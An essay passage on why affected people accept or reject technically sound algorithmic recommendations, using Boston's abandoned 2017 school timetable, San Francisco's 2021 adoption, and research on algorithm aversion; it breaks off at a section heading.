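# Acceptance of technically sound algorithmic recommendations by the people they affect

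## What it means for a sound recommendation to be accepted

Public bodies and companies use algorithms to recommend decisions that affect other people, such as when a school opens, where a bus runs, or who moves up a waiting list. Many of these algorithms are optimisers. Developers express a goal as a quantity and list the limits any plan must respect, and a computer searches for the plan that scores highest. Even when the search works perfectly, the people who would live under the plan sometimes reject it, as many Boston parents did in 2017 when the city announced a computed school timetable.

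People can easily conclude that the families are selfish or confused, or that the machine was heartless, without finding out what the families object to. The word "accept" makes their objections harder to identify, because people use it to mean that they like a plan, that they put up with it, or that they have given up fighting it.

### What an optimiser recommends

Operations research, the discipline that applies mathematical models to the running of organisations, has a standard form for such problems. In the version that Ackoff and Sasieni, in *Fundamentals of Operations Research*, give, a model expresses the value of some performance criterion as a function of variables that the manager controls and variables that the manager does not. Further equations or inequalities often limit how far the controllable ones can move. When a plan serves several goals at once, developers commonly build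 the criterion as a weighted sum:

$$V(x) = w_1 g_1(x) + w_2 g_2(x) + \dots + w_n g_n(x)$$

Here *x* is an option, such as a complete timetable. *g<sub>k</sub>(x)* measures how well that option does on goal *k*, and the weight *w<sub>k</sub>* sets how much one unit of that goal counts relative to one unit of another. The recommendation is the option with the largest *V(x)* among those that satisfy the constraints.

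The objective is the whole of *V*, including its weights. A recommendation is technically sound if it is correct given the objective, the data and the constraints, so that no permitted option scores higher. Changing any of these inputs can change the answer. A different timetable may score highest if children's sleep gets a larger weight relative to fuel, or if the travel times, which were measured in August when the roads were empty, are corrected. The constraints should be questioned too, since a cap on the number of buses may reflect the size of the depot or only last year's budget. Mathematics can determine which *x* is best given these inputs, but not whether people supplied the right ones.

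*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Yao, 2026) describes an idealised "perfect AI" that executes any task flawlessly once someone has specified the goal, the constraints and its role. Yao stipulates that the system has no rightful authority over which purposes should govern or whose interests should count. The idealisation is a thought experiment from an argument about education, and no data support it. It is still useful here because it rules out technical faults, and a person can still ask why a system with no bugs, bias or false figures should pursue its goal.

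### Three households and a timetable

In an invented example, a city of three households is weighing a new school timetable against the current one. The planners count only minutes of free time per day, and they count everybody's minutes equally. Household A would gain 60 minutes, household B would lose 10, and household C would lose 15. The total is 60 − 10 − 15 = 35, compared with 0 for keeping the current timetable, so the new timetable is the technically sound recommendation even though it would leave two of the three households worse off.

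The same three numbers support the opposite recommendation under other rules that a sensible person might choose:

| What the planners compute | New timetable | Current timetable | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of minutes, equal weights | +35 | 0 | New |
| Sum of minutes, B's and C's counting triple | −15 | 0 | Current |
| Households better off minus households worse off | −1 | 0 | Current |
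| Largest loss to any one household (smaller is better) | 15 | 0 | Current |
| Equal weights, but no household may lose more than 10 | Ruled out | 0 | Current |

There is no arithmetical mistake in any row.

Household B can accept that the planners' calculation is correct and still refuse the plan, because the net gain goes to someone else. In *The futures of OR*, a presidential address to Britain's Operational Research Society, Pidd (2001) asked "improvement for whom?" and gave the example of a decision that raises shareholder value and puts many people out of work. Economists have a partial answer in the Kaldor–Hicks test, which counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Household A could do that if a minute is worth the same money to everyone. But the test doesn't require A to actually pay, and unless A does, B is ten minutes a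 day worse off. Still, a personal loss is a weak reason to stop a plan outright. Almost any change to a public timetable hurts someone, and if every loser had a veto, household A would never get its hour.

A refusal can also come from someone who has nothing at stake but weighs the minutes differently. Perhaps C's parents work nights and would lose fifteen minutes of sleep, while A's hour would go to television. The sum reaches zero when a minute of B's or C's counts 2.4 times as much as a minute of A's (60 ÷ 25), and above that ratio the current timetable is better. Rechecking the planners' arithmetic won't show whether 2.4 is too high. Weighting the minutes equally is also a moral position, and although it is a respectable one, someone still has to argue for it.

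The planners' total also leaves some things out. Suppose the older daughter in household B walks her small brother to school, and the new hours would prevent this. If the change takes no extra minutes from anyone, it does not appear in the total. Developers could add the walk as a further goal, and it would change the result if it were worth more than 35 minutes of free time a day. But her parents may regard the walk as a promise they would not trade for any amount of free time, in which case it works more like a constraint than a term in the sum.

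These refusals look alike at a public meeting, but they need different remedies. A payment might make up for B's lost minutes, but it would not address the objection that night workers' sleep should count for more. The developers need to revisit their model to account for the missing walk. Some refusals also rest on a mistake, such as household C's belief that it will lose an hour, and the right remedy for that is a clear explanation.

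A vote may express a preference, a value or a commitment. A preference is a ranking of options. For example, household C prefers the current timetable to the new one. A *stated* preference is what people say they would choose among the options offered to them. A value is something a person thinks is worth having or protecting, such as sleep or equal treatment, and one value can explain many preferences. A commitment, an idea the economist Amartya Sen made prominent, is a reason for acting, such as a duty, loyalty or principle, that a person holds to even when it makes them worse off. A mother in household A who would gain an hour a day, but votes against the plan because she will not take it at her neighbours' expense, acts on a commitment. A tally of preferences would count her "no" with B's and C's and would not show that her reason was different. Yao includes the ability to tell first-order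 desires from reflective commitments among the things people need to set their own goals rather than just adopt whatever an optimiser suggests.

### Accepting, agreeing and complying

Suppose that the city adopts the new timetable. Household B may come to think it is the best option, which is agreement. Or B may still think the planners chose badly but go along with it because the school board had to choose something. This is acceptance, which means willingness to go along with a decision, with or without agreement. Political scientists call it losers' consent when people accept a decision although the outcome they preferred did not prevail. Household C may send its children at the new hour only because the city fines truants. This is compliance, which concerns only behaviour, so attendance records would be the same for compliance and acceptance.

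Agreement, acceptance and compliance are facts about what people think or do. Acceptability is whether a decision deserves acceptance, regardless of what people think of it. Families may put up with a timetable that wrongs them because they never heard of an alternative, or fight one they have no good reason to oppose. So a poll in which most parents back a plan measures something close to acceptance, but it is at most one piece of evidence about whether the plan is acceptable.

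Even household A, which gains from the change, could refuse it if the software vendor had ordered it without the elected school board. The minutes would be the same, but A would object to who decided. *Perceived legitimacy* is the belief, among people subject to a decision, that whoever made it had the right to do so and made it properly. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses "legitimacy" in roughly this sense, following the political theorist David Beetham, and distinguishes it from alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the right objectives and behave safely. For Abiri, legitimacy depends on what gives someone the right to set those objectives, and on whether the people who live under the system accept that authority as justified.

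Abiri's main evidence is social media. The platforms gave far more people the means to speak and organise, but the public still disputed the right of a handful of firms to set the rules for speech. The example is less clear-cut than Abiri suggests, because many critics also complained about alignment: they thought the platforms were optimising for the wrong thing. The example of the vendor and the school board shows the distinction more clearly, because the plan is identical and only who decides on it changes.

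*Normative legitimacy* is the decision-maker's actual right to decide. Judging it requires a moral or political theory of authority, and theorists disagree about which one to use. A skilful publicity campaign can convince people that a decision-maker has this right when it does not, while half the city may not believe that an elected board has it, even though the board has followed its own rules and may well have the right.

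The families in the example are affected people, who bear the consequences whether or not they use the software or have a say. The board is the decision-maker. The developers turn the board's wishes into *V*, and often settle weights that the board never discussed. Yao also distinguishes intermediaries, such as teachers and caseworkers, who need enough independent judgement to avoid approving recommendations automatically. One person can have several of these roles (a board member may have children at the school), but the roles matter when someone reports that a recommendation was accepted, because the board's acceptance doesn't show that the families accepted it.

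### The implementation problem in operations research

Operations researchers were already puzzling over why managers refused recommendations in the early 1960s. Because these managers were decision-makers, the evidence applies to affected people only by analogy. Churchman and Schainblatt (1965), in *The Researcher and The Manager*, defined the "problem of implementation" as determining what scientists and managers should each do to build an effective relationship, so that managers use the results of research.

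The evidence that managers often ignore such results comes from an earlier essay, *Knowledge and Action* (Churchman, 1964), which described experiments that Churchman and Philburn Ratoosh were running at Berkeley. Groups of five subjects managed a small firm in the laboratory, with instructions that contained all the information they needed to work out the right decisions. In some groups, the experimenters placed a person who had already gone through the analysis and was supposed to persuade the rest. The managers almost uniformly did not accept the recommendations. The experimenters presented the solution as graphs, simple arithmetic, ordinary prose and heavier mathematics, both piecemeal and as a full report, but found no evidence that the presentation made a difference. Some of Churchman's graduate students also wrote to the people who had reported cases in *Operations Research* during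 its first six years, and did not find sufficient evidence in any case that management had accepted the recommendations.

The letters are weaker evidence of refusal than they seem, because a lack of evidence that people accepted a recommendation does not show that they refused it. The essay also gives no count of the groups or replies. But the experiments are evidence against the idea that people refuse a correct answer only because nobody has explained it well.

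Churchman's own explanation was that the subjects weren't paying attention. They formed coalitions, agreed among themselves on what mattered, and became too busy to listen. One thing they agreed on was "not going into the red", which Churchman classed as a secondary aspect of the task. But avoiding a loss is an ordinary business goal or constraint. If the analyst's objective gave it no place, some of the subjects may have had a reasonable objection that the experimenters mistook for inattention. Churchman came close to conceding this, writing that scientists who understand only a piece of the manager's world have no justification for asserting that the manager should pay attention to that piece.

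Churchman and Schainblatt judged three approaches inadequate: keeping the functions of researcher and manager separate, communicating better, and persuading harder. They proposed "mutual understanding" between researcher and manager instead. In his reply, *Commentary*, the management scholar Bennis (1965) admired the paper but complained that it hardly explained how anyone would reach such understanding. He thought that trust and open communication could achieve it without anybody probing the other side's unconscious motives. He also suggested that mutual understanding becomes more necessary the more a problem involves human values. Bennis did not test this, but if he was right, a school timetable requires much more mutual understanding than a stock-control rule does.

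Pidd blames frequent failures of implementation on a tempting attitude, which he presents as something close to a parody of the field. On this view, if the analysts have considered all the data and made no mistakes, the resulting decision must be correct. Implementation then means selling the decision to people who would see that it is correct if only they could understand it, and anyone who still disagrees is irrational.

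City planners had a more basic difficulty, which was agreeing on what the problem was. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, called social policy problems "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" problems that science has developed to deal with. They argued that nobody can describe a policy problem definitively, and that a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity. In terms of the weighted sum, people dispute *V* itself. They may think the trouble with the school day is that buses cost too much, that teenagers sleep too little, or that poor neighbourhoods get the worst hours. Each answer gives a different objective and probably a different optimum, and each optimum would be technically sound. Some options can still be ranked. A timetable that took ten minutes from each of the three households and brought no benefit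 would be worse than the current one under any positive weights, but real disputes are seldom that easy to settle.

Ackoff (1979), one of the pioneers of civilian operations research, made a related criticism of the field in *The Future of Operational Research is Past*. He argued that its concept and practice of optimisation were deficient, as was its pursuit of objectivity, and that the field needed rebuilding from its methods to its teaching. According to Pidd, much of this criticism was aimed at academic, mathematical work in the United States. Ackoff wrote that managers face shifting systems of interacting problems, which he called "messes", rather than independent problems (quoted in *Problems of Quantitative Models in Large Management Information Systems*). In the same paper, he held that a partial solution to a whole mess is better than complete solutions to its parts taken separately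 (quoted on the quotation site WIST, 2015).

School hours, parents' shifts, childcare and traffic all affect one another. An optimiser can find the cheapest bus timetable, but if that timetable ends one school's day at half past one, a parent may have to find three hours of childcare. The timetable is still optimal for the buses, but the parent is objecting to something the developers left out of the model.

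## One scheduling problem in two cities: Boston refused, San Francisco adopted

In December 2017, Boston's public schools announced a timetable under which some schools would have ended their day at 1:30 p.m. Parents protested, and the district dropped the timetable that month. In 2021, San Francisco changed the hours of nearly all its public schools with the help of two researchers from the Boston project, and it kept the new hours. Between the two projects, the researchers had changed their method so that officials could explore thousands of timetables instead of receiving one, and they believe this made the difference. It may have, but the two plans also had different goals and fell under different laws, and San Francisco made its change during the pandemic.

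### How opening times determine the number of buses

Boston spent more than a tenth of its billion-dollar school budget on transport, and the size of the bus fleet depended on when the schools opened. One bus can serve three schools that open at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, but if all three open at 8:30, the district needs three buses. Many American districts therefore stagger their opening times.

*From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) traces Boston's school hours to a 1990 policy that sorted schools into tiers opening at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. The policy required the tiers to rotate every five years, but nobody enforced this. By 2017, about 74 percent of high-school students started before 8:00, although the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends that teenagers start no earlier than 8:30. Elementary schools tended to open later in richer neighbourhoods (the correlation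 between household income and opening time was 0.78), and poorer teenagers were more likely than others to start before 7:30.

The MIT team got involved by winning the district's competition for better bus routes. Its algorithm assigned students to stops and joined each school's stops into trips. It drew up several sets of trips for every school, some with fewer buses and some with shorter rides, then chose one set per school so that buses could move efficiently between schools. The algorithm's routes needed 530 buses, down from 650 for Boston's hand-drawn routes. To keep the transition smooth, the district took only 50 buses off the road in the first year, which saved almost $5 million without lengthening the average ride of about 23 minutes. If the schools could change their hours too, 450 buses would be enough.

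To choose those hours, the team gave every pair of schools a cost for every pair of opening times, according to how badly their bus trips would fit together. Each school also had a cost for each opening time taken alone. In outline, the program looked for the timetable with the smallest total:

$$\min_{t}\ \sum_{S} c_{S,t_S} + \sum_{S,S'} c_{S,t_S,S',t_{S'}}$$

Here *t<sub>S</sub>* is the opening time of school *S*. The first sum covers goals that concern one school at a time, such as keeping high schools from opening too early. The second covers goals that depend on two schools together, such as sharing buses, or keeping two large neighbouring high schools from letting out at the same time and crowding the train stop. This is a generalised quadratic assignment problem. The final objective was an average of terms like these, weighted according to the policymakers' priorities.

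The *Boston Globe* put the number of possible timetables at 1 followed by 120 zeroes, too many to check, so the team used local search. The program starts from some timetable, picks a few schools at random, finds the best hours for those schools while holding the others fixed, and repeats this until it stops finding improvements. On artificial districts, changing one school at a time gave near-optimal timetables, as long as the team ran the search from several random starting points. Local search doesn't prove that no better timetable exists, only that any improvement would require moving more schools at once than the program moved. So Boston's timetable was technically sound to a close approximation, and the protesters' reported complaints were not about the approximation.

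### From stated preferences to shared goals

In a survey, families and staff leaned towards opening times between 8:00 and 8:30, but they disagreed widely, even within the same school. At Boston Renaissance, an elementary school that opened at 7:30, only 17 percent of parents named that time as their favourite. The team plotted satisfaction against the number of buses and found that raising the satisfaction score by one point could require dozens more buses and tens of millions of dollars.

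People agreed more readily on broad goals. From 2016 the district asked residents what they valued, and Bertsimas and colleagues report four main goals that emerged: more high-school students starting after 8:00, fewer elementary pupils finishing after 4:00, priority for schools with many special-education students, and lower bus spending, with the savings going to classrooms. The district wanted to achieve all of this equitably. A slide deck from Boston Public Schools (2017) quotes a parent who complained that 9:30 was very late for children and inconvenient for working parents. That parent wanted an earlier start, but presumably would not have accepted every earlier time.

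None of the four goals measures how far a school's hours would move. A plan that shifted a school by two hours could score as well as one that shifted it by ten minutes, provided both met the 8:00 or 4:00 cutoff for the children.

The team explored tens of thousands of trade-offs and found that Boston could reduce both early high-school starts and late elementary finishes at little or no cost. The proposed timetable would have cut the share of high-school students starting before 8:00 from 74 to 6 percent, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33 to 15 percent. The team estimated that up to $18 million could go into classrooms. The School Committee, the city's school board, unanimously approved the new policy.

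The plan would also have spread the sought-after start times, between 8 and 9 a.m., more equally across racial and ethnic groups. The law professor Ellen Goodman reports the district's own analysis in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, published in The Regulatory Review. Under the old schedule, 39 percent of white students had those start times, the highest rate of any major group. Under the new one, about 54 percent of each major group would have had them.

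### What the families saw

The district consulted about 10,000 students, relatives and staff through 17 community meetings and other outreach, then published the timetable nine months before it was to take effect. The timetable would have changed the hours of 84 percent of schools (the designers have since said 85, with a median change of one hour). Some elementary schools were to start at 7:15 instead of 9:30. According to Goodman, some families with children of different ages faced a 90-minute stretch of departures each morning and as many as three bus schedules. Parents said children would lose sleep and families would have to pay for after-school care. Others complained that teenagers would finish too late for jobs and activities.

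More than 8,000 people signed a petition against the plan, and about 80 testified against it at a School Committee meeting, where protesters carried signs such as "Families over algorithms" and drowned out the superintendent. Five city councillors asked the committee to delay the plan. The district shelved it on 22 December, about two weeks after the vote. In January 2019, Bertsimas and colleagues still called this a delay that would allow time to adjust the weights and constraints. Goodman calls it abandonment, which has proved more accurate. She writes that Boston gave up as much as $15 million in savings.

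The district kept the new bus routes, which the same team had computed with much of the same software as the timetable. This is some evidence against the idea that Bostonians would reject any decision made by an algorithm. But the evidence is weak, because the routes left the average ride unchanged and required much smaller changes from families than the timetable would have.

### Why they refused

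Joi Ito, an MIT professor, took the protesters' side and later regretted it. He and Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts signed a newspaper article arguing that critics should blame the political process that set the goals rather than the algorithm. It appeared on the day the district gave up the plan, and they high-fived. Months later, as he recounts in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, members of the MIT team asked to meet him and showed him a photograph of the protest. Nearly everyone in it was white, though only about 15 percent of families in the school system were. He came to think that the old hours had been unfair mostly to poorer families, that the plan was much better for the majority, and that he had helped to defeat the first real improvement in decades.

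On this account, better-off families were defending an advantage, and some surely were. Elementary schools in wealthy neighbourhoods had the later hours, and the MIT team also noticed that most critics came from the wealthier parts of the city. But a photograph of a meeting shows who attended, which is poor evidence of who objected. If the 8-to-9 slot is as desirable as the planners assumed, white students as a group stood to gain, since their share of it would have risen from 39 to about 54 percent. The losers were particular families at particular schools, and group averages contain little information about them.

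Ito's account also leaves out opponents who had no such advantage to defend. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil-rights organisation, and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice both opposed the plan, arguing that poorer households have less flexibility and would struggle to adjust. The district's equity analysis didn't address this concern, because it measured who would get good hours, not who could adjust to the change. A mother on fixed shifts could lose her job over a new opening time even if it was better for her son. The district was also less likely to hear about such cases, because schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates in its survey.

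A third explanation is that the district had consulted residents about goals, and the meetings had not made clear how those goals would change each family's day. Bertsimas and colleagues write that the algorithm lets leaders decide by "an objective standard agreed upon by the community", but people had agreed only to the goals, not to the weights or the resulting start times. A father can sincerely want teenagers to sleep longer and elementary pupils to be home before dark, and then discover in December that his own six-year-old would have to start school at 7:15 as a result.

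Ito thinks families would have agreed the plan was better overall if they had understood what it was optimising. He points to a simulation the *Globe* later published, which let readers trade cost, parents' preferences and student health against one another. Nobody tested whether such a tool would have changed minds in 2017, and Ito doubts that privileged families would have given up their hours voluntarily. He compares the parents to people in a study who approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save many pedestrians, but would never buy one.

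Goodman concedes that the change may have been unacceptable to too many families, however it was explained. She suggests that the team could have rerun the program with more weight on stability, especially for families with children at several schools, though a more stable timetable would have been less equitable. Ito mentions a smaller fix, adding a constraint to rule out the 1:30 dismissals. If either is right, the district could have used the refusal to learn about the objective.

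Goodman also complains that families had no recourse against their result. The district had not asked for any such tool in its competition, so the team had no reason to build one. This is a real defect, but I doubt that an appeal route alone would have saved the plan. Most schools were moving, and the hours depended on one another. If a school won its appeal and returned to 9:30, its buses might no longer be free for the next school, which would then have grounds for an appeal of its own. (Experiments on explanation and appeal, which come up later, mostly concern decisions that are easier to separate.)

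All of these explanations predict what happened: families began protesting when they saw their own school's new hours. Telling the explanations apart would require asking the objectors for their reasons or comparing families who lost under the plan with families who gained, and neither appears in the published accounts.

### San Francisco's spreadsheet

In December 2020 the chief of operations of San Francisco's public schools contacted Arthur Delarue, who had worked on the Boston plan as a student. The district's 133 schools had as many as 18 different opening times, and it had to comply with a new state law on early starts. Delarue took on the work with Zhen Lian and with Sébastien Martin, another member of the Boston team. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* (Delarue, Lian and Martin, 2026) describes their method.

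In an earlier abstract, Lian calls the difficulty a chicken-and-egg dilemma. Researchers can solve the scheduling problem but don't know what to aim for, and the officials who know the district's aims and limits can't solve it. Officials often can't state all their aims in advance, because they discover some only when they see a timetable they dislike.

The researchers proposed interactive optimisation, in which the people choosing a plan repeatedly change the requirements and see new solutions. Their system combined a fast algorithm, a way of generating many different timetables close to the best, and an interface for exploring them. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches, the team replaced Boston's detailed calculation of bus costs with a simpler approximation, which cut the time needed to produce a timetable from 30 minutes to tens of seconds. The team also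 narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand timetables that would not overrun the bus budget. Officials then ticked boxes in a Google spreadsheet to impose constraints, and the tool returned the best remaining options.

By April 2021 the district had its new hours. Schools would open at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, and many neighbouring elementary schools would finish at the same time so that their teachers could train together. The district saves nearly $5.5 million a year on buses.

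The researchers also built a mathematical model of two teams with complementary expertise working towards a shared goal. When each team has to wait for the other, the waiting becomes a bottleneck, and making the teams less dependent on each other helps more than making either one more productive. Suppose, for example, that officials need to ask thirty "what if" questions, one per meeting, with three days between meetings, and that each question takes a researcher an hour to answer. Doubling the researcher's speed would save fifteen hours over three months, whereas a spreadsheet that officials could use on their own would remove most of the three months.

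This model covers policymakers and researchers but not families. Accounts of who used the tool differ. *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a press release from INFORMS, the association that publishes the journal, describes district leaders exploring the timetables. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) includes parents and principals among the users, and says that Boston's plan failed because stakeholders felt excluded. If the users were mainly officials, the tool could have helped them find a timetable that families would tolerate, but it would not have made those families feel included.

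Drossman and colleagues have since replaced the spreadsheet with a language model that discusses timetables in ordinary English. They tested it on ten San Francisco schools with 59,049 possible timetables. Other language models played the stakeholders, each with a hidden formula that scored every timetable. Over nearly 3,500 conversations, the system found the stakeholder's highest-scoring timetable 65 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent after a single exchange, even when the simulated stakeholder tried to share everything relevant. This supports the view that people need to see proposals before they can say what they want. But no simulated stakeholder had to accept somebody else's preferred timetable. Boston's parents had conflicting wishes, and a tool that helps each of them express those wishes may only make the conflict clearer.

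### A survey of 27,000 people, or of 6,304

The main evidence that San Francisco's families approved of the changes is a survey from spring 2022. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* says it covered about 27,000 parents and staff, and INFORMS reports that a majority of nearly 28,000 approved. Both figures seem to count responses.

The 27,000 are almost certainly the people invited, though this is an inference that no source confirms. *Surprise?* (Patel, 2023), a student poster on the survey, reports 6,304 responses, 531 of which left the satisfaction question blank. Response rates ranged from under 10 percent at some schools to almost 50 percent at others. With every school below half, 27,000 responses would have required more than 54,000 invitations. The entire district, including high schools, had only some 50,000 students, and it announced that it was inviting only families and staff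 of elementary and K–8 (kindergarten through eighth grade) schools (SFUSD, 2022). If 27,000 people were invited, the response rate was 23 percent, which is within the range Patel reports.

The average satisfaction was 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. It differed between groups:

| Group | Average satisfaction |
| --- | --- |
| American Indian or Alaskan Native | 2.90 |
| African American | 2.98 |
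| Declined to state | 3.11 |
| Filipino | 3.14 |
| White | 3.24 |
| Two or more races | 3.25 |
| Asian | 3.41 |
| Pacific Islander | 3.68 |

Patel reweighted the answers to match the district's population, and the average rose by at most 0.04. Reweighting corrects for underrepresented groups, but not for differences within a group between people who answered and people who didn't. Respondents at schools with higher response rates were slightly less satisfied, so unhappy parents may have been more likely to reply, in which case 3.26 is too low.

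Getting the preferred start time mattered far more for parents' satisfaction than ethnicity did. Parents whose school had their first-choice time gave an average satisfaction rating of 4.09, compared with 2.73 for those with their second choice and 1.84 for those with their third. Patel estimates that satisfaction fell by 0.031 points for each minute a school's start moved later, so a 50-minute move would lower it by about one and a half points. Most parents surveyed had young children. Later starts were meant to help teenagers, but the district did not survey high school families.

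The survey question measured how satisfied people were with the new times, not whether they thought the district had chosen fairly or whether they accepted the decision. The survey came after the change, and a single score can't show a rise in satisfaction. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, by the journal's editors, nevertheless credits the project with improving stakeholder satisfaction.

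### What else differed between the cities

| | Boston, 2017 | San Francisco, 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Could the district keep its old hours? | Yes | No, state law required changes |
| Were the schools open when it chose? | Yes | Most middle and high schools were closed |
| Notice before the change | Nine months | Eight months at most |
| Was limiting disruption a main goal? | Not among the four | Yes |
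| Estimated savings on buses | Up to $15–18 million | Over $5 million a year |

A 2019 California law barred middle schools from starting before 8:00 and high schools before 8:30. San Francisco parents who objected to the new timetable therefore had to argue for a different change, at least for older children, whereas Boston's protesters could demand that nothing change, and they succeeded. The law may also explain benefits that the designers credit to their redesign. *Breaking the Early Bell* (Dou, Gihleb and colleagues, 2025) found that the law improved sleep and academic performance across the state, and a timetable drawn up by hand would also have let San Francisco's teenagers sleep later.

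The pandemic had already broken the routines that a new timetable would normally disturb. The Nation (2024) reports that most of San Francisco's middle and high-school students stayed out of their buildings for 17 months, until August 2021, when the new hours began. Delarue calls this a chance to start with a clean slate. San Francisco's families also had less warning than Boston's, since the project began only in December 2020. Short notice alone therefore can't make a plan fail, though it may matter more when people have a settled routine to lose.

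The researchers had changed the objective as well as the method. Drossman and colleagues describe San Francisco's two competing objectives as low transport costs and little disruption to families. Boston's four goals had not included disruption. A district that gave disruption enough weight might have avoided a revolt even with a single timetable and no spreadsheet. Delarue says the team was looking for "good enough" timetables this time, and the smaller savings are consistent with a less disruptive plan.

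Almost all the favourable evidence comes from people who designed the method. The district's survey page refers participants to the ethics board at Northwestern University, where Martin works, and Patel's poster describes a collaboration with Delarue's team. The figures may still be right, but these ties are a reason to read the headline claims closely. For example, the paper's claim that the district updated all 133 schools in 2021 is slightly off, because SFUSD lists three K–8 schools that were not due to change until autumn 2022.

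Other California districts would make a better comparison than Boston, since they faced the same law and many had to change their hours without this tool. The California School Boards Association's *Late Start Report 2024* (2024) notes that the state neither planned nor funded a formal evaluation. The association ran its own study, using focus groups, interviews and a survey answered by 325 leaders in 219 unified and high-school districts. Those leaders can report how the change went for their schools, but finding out whether families accepted it would require asking the families.

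## Testing whether people object to the machine, the result or the process

A father who carried a "Families over algorithms" sign in Boston might have distrusted software, hated his son's new school hours, or resented how the district chose them. Asking families whether they accept a timetable does not show which of these they object to. Asking the father for his reasons may not either, because "The algorithm is unfair" sounds better at a public meeting than "I want to keep my school's hours", and he may not know how he would have felt if a human planner had proposed the same hours. Experiments can separate these reasons. Researchers change the source of a decision, its result or its procedure, keep the other two the same, and see whether people judge the decision differently.

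### Changing one thing at a time

In an invented example, a district writes to 400 families about a timetable that it tells them is hypothetical. It randomly assigns 100 families to each of four versions of the letter.

| Who drew up the timetable | The family's result | Procedure | Families who would go along |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | School opens two hours earlier | Staff choose | 30% |
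| A transport officer | School opens two hours earlier | Staff choose | 33% |
| Software | School opens ten minutes earlier | Staff choose | 72% |
| Software | School opens two hours earlier | Staff choose after public hearings | 41% |

Let *A(s, r, p)* be the share of families who would go along with a decision from source *s*, with result *r* for them, reached by procedure *p*. The effect of the source is the difference between two versions that share the same *r* and *p*:

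$$A(\text{officer}, r, p) - A(\text{software}, r, p) = 33 - 30 = 3 \text{ points}$$

By the same method, the smaller move adds 42 points and the hearings add 11. With 100 families per version, chance alone would typically shift each difference by about 7 points (the standard error). Chance could therefore easily explain the 3-point difference but not the 42-point one. The district would need to send more letters to be sure about the 11-point difference.

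The district would learn that using a human planner probably wouldn't have made families accept the plan, but not why they refuse a two-hour move. Some may want to keep their own routine, and others may think nobody should have to put a six-year-old on a bus in the dark.

Real experiments are harder to interpret than this one. If families are told that software drew up the timetable, they may assume that nobody considered special cases, so changing the source also changes the procedure they imagine. The effects may also interact. For example, a bad result might hurt more when it comes from a person. Comparing the four letters wouldn't reveal this, because none combines the transport officer with the ten-minute move.

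### The same advice from a person or a machine

In *Algorithm Aversion*, one of the most influential papers on this question, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants choose whether their own reward would depend on the future predictions of a statistical algorithm or of a human forecaster. People who had watched the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. The researchers attributed this to people losing confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

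Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people were more likely to follow the same advice when it came from an algorithm than from a person. They noted in a footnote that other researchers cite the 2015 paper as a measure of how often people use algorithms in general, although it is about what happens after people see an algorithm err. The two findings are then compatible, because people may trust an algorithm at first and give up on it too quickly after seeing it err.

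Both papers are about people who use forecasts or advice, so they apply to affected people only by analogy. But families who live under a timetable would see its failures every morning, and the 2015 result is a reason to expect them to forgive a computer's late buses less readily than a planner's. (Letting people adjust an algorithm is one possible remedy, which comes up later along with explanations and appeals.)

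*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and six colleagues, statistically combines 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI to humans when they saw AI as more capable at the task and did not think the task required personal treatment; otherwise, they preferred humans.

The researchers measured the preference with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. It was 0.27 in favour of AI when both conditions held (95 percent confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37) and 0.50 in favour of humans otherwise (0.37 to 0.63). If ratings follow a bell curve, someone judging the AI would give a higher rating than someone judging the human about 58 percent of the time in the first case and 36 percent in the second. Both preferences are modest, and many people in every group lean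 the other way.

The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* analyzes the four combinations separately. The table shows the results after the researchers removed eight outliers. Its last column gives the range that should contain the effect in about four out of five new studies.

| AI seen as more capable? | Personal treatment seen as needed? | Average *d* (positive favours AI) | Range for a new study |
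| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

People still preferred the human when they thought the task was personal, even if the AI was better at the job. But three of the four ranges include zero, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular dispute. The researchers also sorted tasks by how much logic or emotion they involve, but neither measure identified where people prefer AI. This counts against the common idea that people are happy with machines for anything analytical.

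Coders, rather than the participants themselves, rated capability and personalisation for each of the 93 kinds of decision, which included cancer diagnosis. This makes the result hard to apply to affected people, because people in different roles see the same decision differently. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives the example of a recruiter who regards ranking résumés as impersonal work that AI does well, while the applicants consider it very personal. Similarly, planners probably see a school timetable as a problem about buses, while a mother on fixed shifts is concerned with whether she can keep her job.

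Study design also affects the results. People responded more favourably to AI when studies measured attitudes instead of behaviour, and when each participant judged only an AI or only a human instead of comparing the two. A district that surveys attitudes may therefore find more acceptance than it will in September. Responses were also more favourable when the AI was a physical robot, and in countries with low unemployment. Lu suggests that people who fear being replaced by AI are less likely to embrace it, but a difference between countries cannot show that unemployed people think this way.

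*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a separate meta-analysis of consumers, covers 440 results from 76,142 people and finds a small average resistance to AI (*d* of about −0.2). It concludes that this resistance depends strongly on context, is changing quickly, and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. A general dislike of algorithms is therefore a weak and unstable basis for explaining why people refuse a recommendation.

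### Patients who think they are exceptions

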